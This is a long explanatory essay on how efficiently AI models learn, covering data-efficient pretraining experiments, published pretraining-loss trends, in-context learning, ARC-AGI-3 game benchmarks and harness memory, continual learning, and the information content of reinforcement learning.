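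The finished model can take much less computation to run. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate new text, then trained one model of 300 million parameters on a mixture of that text and the original. It kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of its size. Even a model that learned from a single model of its own size outperformed the one it learned from, despite having no outside information, so the first model had left some of the information in the original 200 million tokens unused.

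The paper's largest figure, 17.5, comes from a different experiment. Kim and colleagues further trained a finished model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on mathematical text. Eight copies that trained on 4 billion tokens and pooled their predictions averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. An ordinary run on the full set of 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. However, the ordinary run used another team's standard settings, and the same settings gave 30.6% with 4 billion tokens. The additional 69 billion tokens added only 8.6 points, so a modest improvement in the score corresponds to a very large saving in data.

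A later public contest, NanoGPT Slowrun, gives entrants 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited time and computing power. The lowest loss on unseen text wins. *q0* (2026), a paper on training with very many epochs, describes these rules and converts losses into data savings by comparison with nanochat, an ordinary small model trained on varying amounts of text. The paper's starting recipe, before its own improvements, did as well on 100 million tokens as nanochat did on a billion, a tenfold saving.

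That tenfold saving is not necessarily better than Kim and colleagues' fivefold one, because they tuned the recipe they compared against. Nanochat's loss is 4.73 at 100 million tokens and 3.88 at 200 million, so an entrant gets a good deal of credit for avoiding Nanochat's poor performance at 100 million. Between 1 billion and 1.4 billion tokens, Nanochat's loss falls by only 0.08, so an entrant who improves by that much can raise the saving from tenfold to fourteenfold.

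These experiments show that the Chinchilla formula is not a limit on what can be learned from a given text, but they don't come near to closing the gap with people. If the fivefold saving held at frontier scale and multiplied the sevenfold or eightfold saving from size, developers would need about a fortieth of the data. That would cut 20 trillion tokens to 500 billion, still 2,500 times a person's total. Given a person's 200 million tokens and unlimited computing power, the best recipe of Kim and colleagues would produce a model about as good as one trained in the standard way on a billion tokens. Frontier models train on at least 10,000 times that many.

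Other uses for the spare computing power may work better. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* examines one of them, training the network on synthetic data before any natural language.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Experiments with 200 million tokens may miss improvements that companies have made privately at full scale. Some evidence appeared on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of what modern AI does comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus, so progress in prediction is the thing to track. It also proposes that companies use pretraining loss to agree on shared safety limits.

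OpenAI measured every model on the same text from its own code, which it had kept out of training. It published the results as log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted one straight line to the losses until early 2026 and another to those from February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year in the first period and about 0.156 a year in the second, seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times) reported in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732* (2026) that this model had reached a loss of 0.732, which corresponds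 to giving the correct token a typical probability of 48%.

Steady growth in computing power would not produce such a bend. In the Chinchilla formula, halving the part of the loss above E takes about 90 times as much computing power with the 2022 constants and about 50 times with the 2024 ones. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the loss falls by a little less each year. Something else must have changed in 2026, or the measurements are misleading.

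Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, discusses two possible problems with the measurements. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so an uncorrected chart would make GPT-4o look worse than it was. That could hide some progress in 2024, but it wouldn't explain a sudden fall two years later. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small. The second line also depends on only a few models, all from within one year.

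In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers an undramatic explanation for the bend, pointing out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Brockman described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, OpenAI solved its training problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements, and then used computing power it had been unable to exploit. gw doesn't insist on this but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. The early part of the record fits it well, and is flat enough to make almost any recovery look like a dramatic acceleration. Mowshowitz observes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5.

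We can't tell from this whether the newer models learn more from each token, because OpenAI published only losses and dates, not how much data each model trained on. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would separate bigger training runs from better ones, but a better run could still be the result of better text rather than better learning. OpenAI tests on code, so it could lower the loss just by putting more code into the training mix. Raschka gives the amount of code as an example of the unglamorous decisions that improve pretraining.

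Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that the company's loss has also fallen over time, and says loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the two companies' figures can't be compared directly, because the companies use different tokens and data.

Loss is an incomplete guide to ability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. Ability and pretraining also advanced at different times. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index combining many benchmarks starts to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. OpenAI's pretraining was close to a standstill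 at the time.

Conversely, it is unclear why such indices show no matching jump in 2026. METR hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model that gains a lot from writing out long chains of thought can score well despite a mediocre loss, so loss and index scores need not move together.

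### Better data or better learning

Patel thinks most of the progress in pretraining comes from data, though researchers often describe it as algorithmic, meaning that developers reach the same loss with less computing power. He points to Epoch AI's finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A developer that is behind can copy a leader's data by collecting answers from its public model, but it can't copy training tricks or details of architecture that way. Patel argues that catching up would be harder if the tricks were the main source of progress.

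This is reasonable but indirect evidence. Tricks also spread through published papers and people who change jobs, and a company may independently discover what a rival has found, particularly once it knows that something works.

The usual way of estimating algorithmic progress can't resolve the disagreement, because it doesn't separate better learning methods from better data. Researchers take the Chinchilla formula, assume that better methods have the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters and the amount of data each year, and fit the yearly multiplier to models from different years. But removing junk from a corpus also gets more out of each token, so cleaner text raises the multiplier just as a better learning method would. Patel could accept the estimate in full and still hold that nearly all of the progress comes from better data.

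Contests that fix the training text avoid this problem. In the NanoGPT speedrun, after which the Slowrun is named, entrants compete to train a small language model to a set loss on a set corpus in the shortest time. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that most of the improvement in the speedrun's records came from needing fewer calculations, and a fairly small part from running the same calculations faster. Since the models stay about the same size, fewer calculations should mostly mean fewer training tokens. The corpus is fixed, so in this contest, at least, better learning methods have reduced the data needed.

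The speedrun models are thousands of times smaller than frontier models, and a trick that works at that size can fail at a larger one. So Patel may still be right about the frontier, where companies reveal too little about their data for outsiders to check. He may also be right because companies had little incentive to save data, not because saving it is impossible. While fresh text was plentiful, a company would have gained little from a method that saved three quarters of the data but required thousands of times as much computation. That incentive grows as computing power outpaces the supply of text. Kim and colleagues found their savings with weight decay and ensembles, which are both decades old.

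## Learning new tasks during use, and keeping what is learned

For someone giving a trained model a new task, the number of examples or attempts it needs matters more than how much text it was pretrained on. By that measure, the best models of late 2026 match or beat people in one carefully tested setting, a set of small video games without instructions. But they lose nearly everything they learn in a game when it ends, unless software saves it.

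### How a model learns from its prompt

Given a prompt with the lines "2 → 4", "3 → 9" and "5 →", a good language model will continue with 25. Its weights stay fixed, but attention carries information from the examples into the activations (the network's list of numbers for each token) at the last arrow. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, describes one circuit that does this. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came next. Other circuits appear to match more abstract patterns, so by the last line the activations can represent something like "square the number".

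Two examples are enough because pretraining has supplied a prior. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues put this in mathematical form in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They reasoned that each document in a corpus has some hidden theme or task behind it, which a model must infer in order to predict the text well. If θ stands for a possible task, the ideal prediction is

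p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | θ, prompt) × p(θ | prompt), summed over all θ,

where p(θ | prompt) is proportional to p(prompt | θ) × p(θ).

Say the candidates are doubling, squaring and adding two, with prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. All three turn 2 into 4, so the first example doesn't change their probabilities. The second example turns 3 into 9, which rules out doubling, which would give 6, and adding two, which would give 5. The probability of squaring therefore rises from 0.3 to 1. The idea is that the network's predictions roughly match the results of this calculation, not that it does the calculation explicitly.

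If that were a complete account, a model could never learn a task to which its training had given zero probability, however many examples it saw. Chollet described language models in much this way in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), as stores of small programs from which the prompt retrieves one.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether models learn new tasks from the examples in a prompt. Sewon Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, and accuracy on classification tasks hardly fell. The models had mostly used the examples to identify the type of task. But when Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) consistently reversed the labels, so that positive reviews were labelled negative, large models followed the new labels far more than small ones did. Allan Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers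 on problems of fitting a line to points. With few distinct problems in the training set, the networks treated every new problem as one of the old ones, as Bayesian inference predicts if only the training problems are considered possible. With enough distinct problems, the networks began to solve new ones properly, which that kind of inference would never do.

Real models also depart from the Bayesian formula in ways that hurt their performance. Yao Lu and colleagues (2022) found that reordering the same examples could drop a model from near the best known accuracy to near chance, although the order of independent examples carries no information. So the Bayesian reading explains well why a rich prior speeds up learning, but not how different a task can be from a model's training before the model fails to learn it.

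Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, gives a more realistic test, since the web contains almost nothing in it. In 2024 Google put a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences into the prompt of Gemini 1.5, which then translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues reported in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024) that nearly all of the book's benefit came from its example sentences and very little from its explanations of grammar. These models learned quickly from examples but poorly from stated rules, which gives some support to the view that they are weak at reasoning from first principles, though the models are now old.

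### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this kind of learning. In versions 1 and 2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old solutions is of little direct use. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a version 1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve a version 2 puzzle, which combines several rules.

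Version 1 of the ARC benchmark came out in 2019, and scores on it stayed low through five years of scaling. Language models that answered straight away did badly on it however large they were, and they still do. Scores rose only when models began to reason at length before answering, first with OpenAI's o1 and o3. On Version 2, entries reached high scores in less than two years. The winning entry in the 2025 contest, which bars internet access and limits computing power, scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's entry scored 91.25% in the results of 4 December 2026, and that three other teams passed 85%.

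The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that the frontier models had practised on ARC-style puzzles. A company can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. ARC puzzles represent colours as numbers, and when the Foundation tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning named the right colours for the numbers although the prompt neither explained this code nor mentioned ARC. A model that has practised on a dense sample of similar puzzles needs to learn much less to solve a new one.

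### Games without instructions

Version 3, which the Foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven actions, such as pressing a direction key or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or what counts as winning. In the game ls20, for example, the player has to discover that it is carrying a symbol, that touching certain markers rotates or recolours the symbol, that the symbol must match a target, and that moving uses up energy. In later levels, the player has to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

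The Foundation made 25 games public and keeps the other 110 private for scoring. The private games are harder and use mostly different mechanics, so practicing on the public ones should help less than it did with the older puzzles.

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people took when they first met the same game. For level *l*, let *h* be the human baseline and *a* the model's count. The technical paper defines the level's score as

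S_l = min(1.15, h/a)²

and gives an uncompleted level zero. (As printed, the equation would allow 132% for a very fast level, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation both put the maximum at 115%.) A game with *n* levels, of which the model completes the first *k*, scores

E = min[ (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·S_n) / (1 + … + n) ],

and the final score is the average over all games.

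If level 4 of a five-level game has a baseline of 20 actions, a model that needs 40 has an efficiency of one half, which is squared to give a level score of 25%. If the model also matched the baseline on levels 1 to 3 but never finished level 5, its score for the game would be (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%. Without finishing level 5, the most it could score is 10/15, or 67%. Because efficiency is squared, blind search scores close to zero, since a model that takes ten times as many actions as a person gets 1% for the level.

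About ten members of the public tried each game, and for each level the Foundation sets the baseline at the median among those who completed it, or the slower of the middle two if their number is even. This is stricter than it sounds, because many people did not finish. The counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145, or 42%, reached the end. Only 2 of 14 people finished the game bp35. The Foundation's claim that people can solve every game means that at least two people, and typically five or more, solved each one. OpenAI estimated in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would score 48%.

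The models' scores rose from almost nothing to the top of the scale in under six months.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | With the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
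| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 when they were still scoring below half a percent. The first failure it lists is that a model correctly identified the immediate effect of an action but drew a wrong conclusion from it about how the game worked.

GPT-6 Astra mostly got the account right. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one of its runs, which scored 98.6%, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that when a frontier model grasps the mechanics at all, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even once they could finish the games.

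### What the model keeps between moves

The two columns of scores in the table differ because a game lasts much longer than one reply. After every action, the harness selects what the model will see next, and the model effectively loses whatever is left out.

In July, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but it had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A single grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about 42 grids, and a hard level can take hundreds of moves.

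OpenAI reran the public ARC-AGI-3 games with two settings that its own products use. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, has the model summarise a long history instead of losing the start of it. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. Chollet accepted the change. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considered general settings open to every customer fair, but not harnesses that people had built for the benchmark.

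ARC Prize now publishes scores from both its standard harness and a provider adapter. The standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it writes. The adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. Even at the lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, against 35.2% in the standard harness. There should be little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the benefit probably comes from keeping a better record of the game.

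Astra still took dense notes, inventing a shorthand for each game that recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans in something like algebra. The standard harness therefore tests a real skill, writing down what you will need later, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But a low score on it may reflect poor note-taking rather than slow learning. People taking the test had no scratch pad and didn't need one, because they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier.

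Better memory also made the run cheaper. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,098. With the adapter, it scored 99.9% at a cost of $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for a win, which is roughly $35 per solved game at the 42% success rate on the public games. So Astra matched people in the number of actions but cost about ten times as much per solved game. The brain's energy alone, priced as electricity, would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

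### Writing the rules as a program

A model can also keep its knowledge of a game as code. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which the model writes a program that predicts the next screen from the current screen and an action. The harness replays every move made so far through the program and lists the wrong predictions, which the model uses to correct its rules. Once the program fits the history, the model can search inside it for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, without making any real moves. The harness then carries out the plan one action at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction. In ls20, for instance, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but the key turned blue. The model had found a marker that changes colours, and it could add that rule to the program.

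With Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2% on the public games and used 57% as many actions as the human baseline. The same model scored 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding harness, which already lets it keep notes and run programs. The team then removed one component at a time and tested an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten hardest games.

| Version of Schema | RHAE |
|---|---|
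| Complete | 72.9% |
| No replay of past moves to check the rules | 62.3% |
| No search for plans inside the program | 59.2% |
| Rules in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| No stopping at the first surprise | 52.4% |

Without the last safeguard, the model once assumed it could use a refuelling station twice, carried on for 42 actions after the first sign that it was wrong, and ran out of energy.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that frontier models already have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments and only need the right harness to use it. The public games alone are weak evidence for this because they are easier than the hidden ones. The Foundation does not treat scores on them as a sign of progress, since anyone can get 100% by replaying recorded human solutions. It also found that a harness developed on three public games raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97% on a variant of one game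 but left it at 0% on another. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, an earlier web version of the Schema result, reran games that had weak scores with a second model and kept the better score. The September paper reaches 99.2% with one model.

Stronger support comes from another benchmark, DiG-bench, whose games consist of short strings of letters and symbols. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won 11 of 21 games in the basic harness and 19 with Schema. At maximum effort, it won 19 in the basic harness and all 21 with Schema. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), which compares four versions of a coding agent on ARC-AGI-3, likewise finds that every version improves with a stronger model and more reasoning. The elaborate harness seems to help most when the model is weak.

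### How much the scores show

On these games, models learn from as little experience as people do. This contradicts the claim that foundation models always learn less efficiently, but not the claim about training, because RHAE counts only actions inside the game. It leaves out the trillions of tokens a model was trained on, and also what people knew before they played, though the platform game with disguised objects showed how much they rely on that knowledge. A model can also think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

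Some of Astra's earlier training may have been practice for the test. OpenAI has not disclosed whether Astra trained on invented games in the ARC style, and it would be easy to make thousands of them by imitating the 25 public examples. The hidden games were designed to be unlike the public ones, which limits how much such training could help. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set that passes through the companies' servers, so some leakage is possible. Entries in the 2026 contest avoid that risk because they run offline on a fully private set. Tufa Labs won that contest with 72.56%, using open models and limited hardware. I see no way that leaked answers could explain such a score, but contestants prepare specially for these games, so we can't infer from it how a model with no preparation would do.

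It is also unclear which abilities the ARC tests measure. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), Keya Hu and colleagues treated the version 1 puzzles as images and trained a small vision network on them from scratch, without language. With further training on each puzzle's own examples, the network scored 60.4%, about the same as an average person. If a network with no general knowledge can do that, a good score on version 1 is weak evidence of general intelligence. For version 3, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning. The Foundation disagrees, because the same models can solve some games from the same text grids when given a good strategy. Perception may matter more in some games and planning in others.

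The games are also very simple worlds. Nothing changes until the player acts, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. ARC Prize makes this point itself. It calls Astra's result a step change and accepts that Astra passed the test it had set, but does not regard Astra as AGI. It said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The next version of the test, planned for early 2027, will measure the ability to invent new ideas.

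WeirdML, another test of unfamiliar problems, shows no such leap. In this benchmark by Håvard Tveit Ihle, a model must write a program that learns from an odd dataset, such as shapes that appear only as scattered points. The model sees how well its program did and gets a few chances to improve it. Scores have risen steadily, but Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, even though its combined index of capabilities rises faster from 2024 on. If the jump on ARC-AGI-3 reflected a sudden general improvement in learning, some trace of it should appear in WeirdML.

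### The limits of notes

A person who has played the game ls20 once will play it better next month, but a model can do so only if the first game is in its context or its notes. The context windows of frontier models hold around a million tokens, or 750,000 words. At Patel's rate of 30,000 words a day, that is 25 days of listening and reading for a person. Longer windows take much more computation because standard attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons.

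Harnesses work around the limit in several ways. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. When its context fills up, it starts a new one and reads the files. No weights change during the games, though one version of the agent used weights that reinforcement learning had already improved. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 contest, with one graphics card and nine hours of running time. Alexis Fox and colleagues, who won the contest's prize for the best paper, keep the complete history outside the context and let the model search it with code. A cruder approach can also work for a while. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs won an earlier prize with The Duck, an agent that discards its oldest messages.

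Notes work well for these games because a few sentences or a short program can state all the rules. Many skills can't be written down so completely. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Patel imagined teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions about what went wrong. No set of instructions would be enough to teach someone to play. Text can still record much of what people learn in an office job, such as a client's preferences or the reason for an odd line of code, so the comparison applies most strongly to skills that depend on judgement or feel. Whoever keeps the notes also has to choose what to record before knowing what will matter, and the same choice comes up again each time compaction shortens the record.

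### Changing the weights

The obvious alternative is to keep training the model during use, but this can damage its older skills. Gradient descent changes whatever parameters will reduce the error on the new material, including parameters that older skills depend on, and that error doesn't measure the damage. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen named the problem catastrophic interference in 1989, after a small network that had learned to add one to a number lost the skill while learning to add two. Researchers now usually call it catastrophic forgetting.

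Mixing old material in with the new prevents much of the loss, but it makes every small lesson expensive. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind tried to protect the important parameters instead, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017). Their method minimises

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²,

where θ_i* is the old value of parameter *i* and F_i estimates how much the old tasks depend on it. Important parameters become stiff, and the rest stay free to move. A network trained this way could learn several Atari games in turn, though it never did as well as a separate network for each game. As tasks accumulate, fewer parameters remain free.

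A more recent method gives the model a large bank of memory slots, only a few of which are active for any one token. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a model new facts by updating only the slots that those facts used much more than ordinary text did. The model's score on a set of general questions fell by 11%. It fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, and by 71% with a popular method that uses less compute by training a small add-on to the weights. The model learned the new facts equally well with all three methods. However, facts are the easiest thing to store in separate slots, and learning a new way of working might require changing far more of the network.

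Test-time training works around forgetting, normally by restoring the model's original weights after each task. For an ARC puzzle, the system makes a small training set by rotating the grids and swapping the colours in the few examples, trains briefly on it, and then answers. The technique reached 53.5% on version 1 in the 2024 contest. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the winning entry on version 2 in 2025 also used it, as did the third-placed entry, which scored 12.64%. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde skipped pretraining. His small transformer starts from random weights, trains for an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles with the test answers hidden, and scores 44% on version 1 but only 7% on version 2. In 2026, a 76-million-parameter model that also started from scratch reached 35.69% on version 2, so a network can learn a fair amount of this kind of reasoning without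 first training on internet text.

Arnuv Tandon and colleagues applied the same idea to long documents in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025). Their model keeps only a short window of exact text and trains some of its weights on the rest as it reads. At 3 billion parameters, it predicted long texts as well as a transformer with full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast on 128,000 tokens, but it was much worse at retrieving a particular detail from far back in the text. This is roughly what one would expect if the weights store the general sense of a text but not its exact wording, and it suggests that a model would benefit from both kinds of memory.

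Nested learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed in 2025, generalises this. In an ordinary transformer, the activations change with every token and the weights stay fixed after training. Nested learning adds blocks that update at speeds in between, so that information the model receives repeatedly can move from fast blocks to slower, more durable ones. The test model, Hope, did somewhat better than transformers of the same size, up to 1.3 billion parameters, at predicting text and answering common-sense questions. Those tests provide little evidence about whether it would keep a skill for months.

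Rich Sutton considers learning during use essential. He and Khurram Javed argued in *The Big World Hypothesis* (2024) that the world is always much larger than any agent, so training in advance cannot prepare an agent for everything, and it must keep adapting to the part of the world it is in. Networks trained with the standard algorithms can gradually lose the ability to learn, which is a separate problem from forgetting. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two new kinds of image. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model's.

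Their remedy, continual backpropagation, tracks how much each unit in the network contributes to the units after it. At each step, it resets a tiny fraction of the least useful units to random values and sets their outgoing connections to zero so that the reset doesn't disturb the network's output. Networks trained this way kept learning over thousands of tasks. The method keeps a network able to learn new things but does not protect what it has already learned, so it would have to be combined with something like Lin's memory slots. Dohare and colleagues also used networks that were far smaller than a language model and started with no pretrained knowledge to lose.

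## Reinforcement learning and the cost of each new skill

Because models do not reliably keep learning after release, developers try to train them in advance for the work they will do. Pretraining covers whatever people have written about at length. The model practises other skills, such as repairing a large program or filing a report in a company's software, through reinforcement learning. Each skill takes many attempts and considerable expert help.

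### One step of training

Much of the published work uses a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. A step starts with a task whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem. The model makes a group of attempts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. The checker gives each attempt a reward *r*, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then calculates each attempt's advantage, which *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) defines as

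A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If 2 of 8 attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Gradient descent makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to each attempt's advantage. The formula gives no added benefit for changing a token's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, so that one lucky group doesn't change the model too much.

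Every token in an attempt has the same advantage, so the update reinforces any pointless detour on the way to a right answer and penalises good reasoning that came before a mistake at the end. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, called a value function, to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which takes less computation. A value function could supply the earlier feedback that Sutskever wants. DeepSeek had found it hard to judge a half-finished chain of thought, but Sutskever told Patel that deep learning could do it.

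### Why the model must already succeed sometimes

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for tasks that a model practically never solves. On the paper's set of hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35%, even with 16 attempts at each. Starting the model partway through a correct solution made many of the others learnable.

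A model with a pass rate of 1 in 1,000 on a task has less than a 1% chance of getting any right answer in a group of 8 attempts, and about a 12% chance in a group of 128. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, report that developers want a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. Tasks that start with a pass rate of zero can become learnable as the model improves on easier ones.

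*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's performance during training. The correlation doesn't prove that the wasted attempts held the model back, because a weaker model will fail more problems anyway.

Developers have to raise the model's pass rate before RL can begin. They often do this with mid-training, a late stage of next-token prediction on material that resembles the target tasks, including demonstrations by human experts.

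AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, shows how much practice RL can take without a broadly pretrained model. The network first learned to imitate people from about 18 years' worth of recorded games, because random play would hardly ever have won. It then played against versions of itself for roughly 13,300 years of game time and reached the top league in 2019. That is about 4,000 times as long as the 3.3 years someone would play by practising eight hours a day for ten years. But AlphaStar had never learned anything except StarCraft, so the ratio is weak evidence of how much practice a pretrained language model needs.

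### How much a score can teach

Information theory offers a rough way to compare learning from a score with learning from an example. If a model gives an event the probability *p*, seeing the event provides log₂(1/*p*) bits of information. Suppose the answer to a question is one token and the model gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 1,000. Showing the model that token provides log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits.

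In RL, the model guesses and learns only whether it was right. A success would also provide 10 bits, but it happens once in 1,000 attempts. Each failure provides about 0.0014 bits, since the model was almost certain to fail. The average is

H(p) = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p)),

which comes to 0.011 bits per attempt, nearly 900 times less than the model would get from seeing the answer.

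| Pass rate | Bits from a pass-or-fail score | Bits from seeing the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 |

For a one-token answer, a demonstration and a pass-or-fail score provide the same amount of information at a 50% pass rate, and the score provides more above that rate. But real answers are much longer. A demonstration provides information at every token, whereas a score provides at most one bit for the whole attempt. The unreleased OpenAI model with a loss of 0.732 would get about 1.06 bits from each token of code, so 10,000 tokens would provide more than 10,000 bits. Much of that information concerns arbitrary choices of name and layout that nobody could predict.

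In his earlier essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimated that RL on very long tasks provides less than one bit of information per million tokens the model generates. He estimated that it provides about a millionth as much information per unit of computing power as pretraining. He warned that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may not absorb all the information it receives from either kind of training.

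The count leaves out how useful each bit is. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a reply to Ord and Patel, points out that RL often takes a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly within a few hundred or thousand training steps, and that sometimes ten steps bring a clear gain. The essay argues that every bit from a score concerns success at the task, while most of the bits in pretraining concern incidental details of the text. As evidence, it notes that training a model to predict every token in its own successful attempts usually works less well than RL, even though this provides far more bits than the scores do.

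That is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the count that RL can't work, though the essay calls itself speculative. It is a weaker defence of the models' efficiency, because one step can contain thousands of attempts. Ten steps, each with 128 tasks and 16 attempts per task, come to more than 20,000 attempts. The essay also says that RL can change a pretrained model only slightly, and could not teach it a language from scratch.

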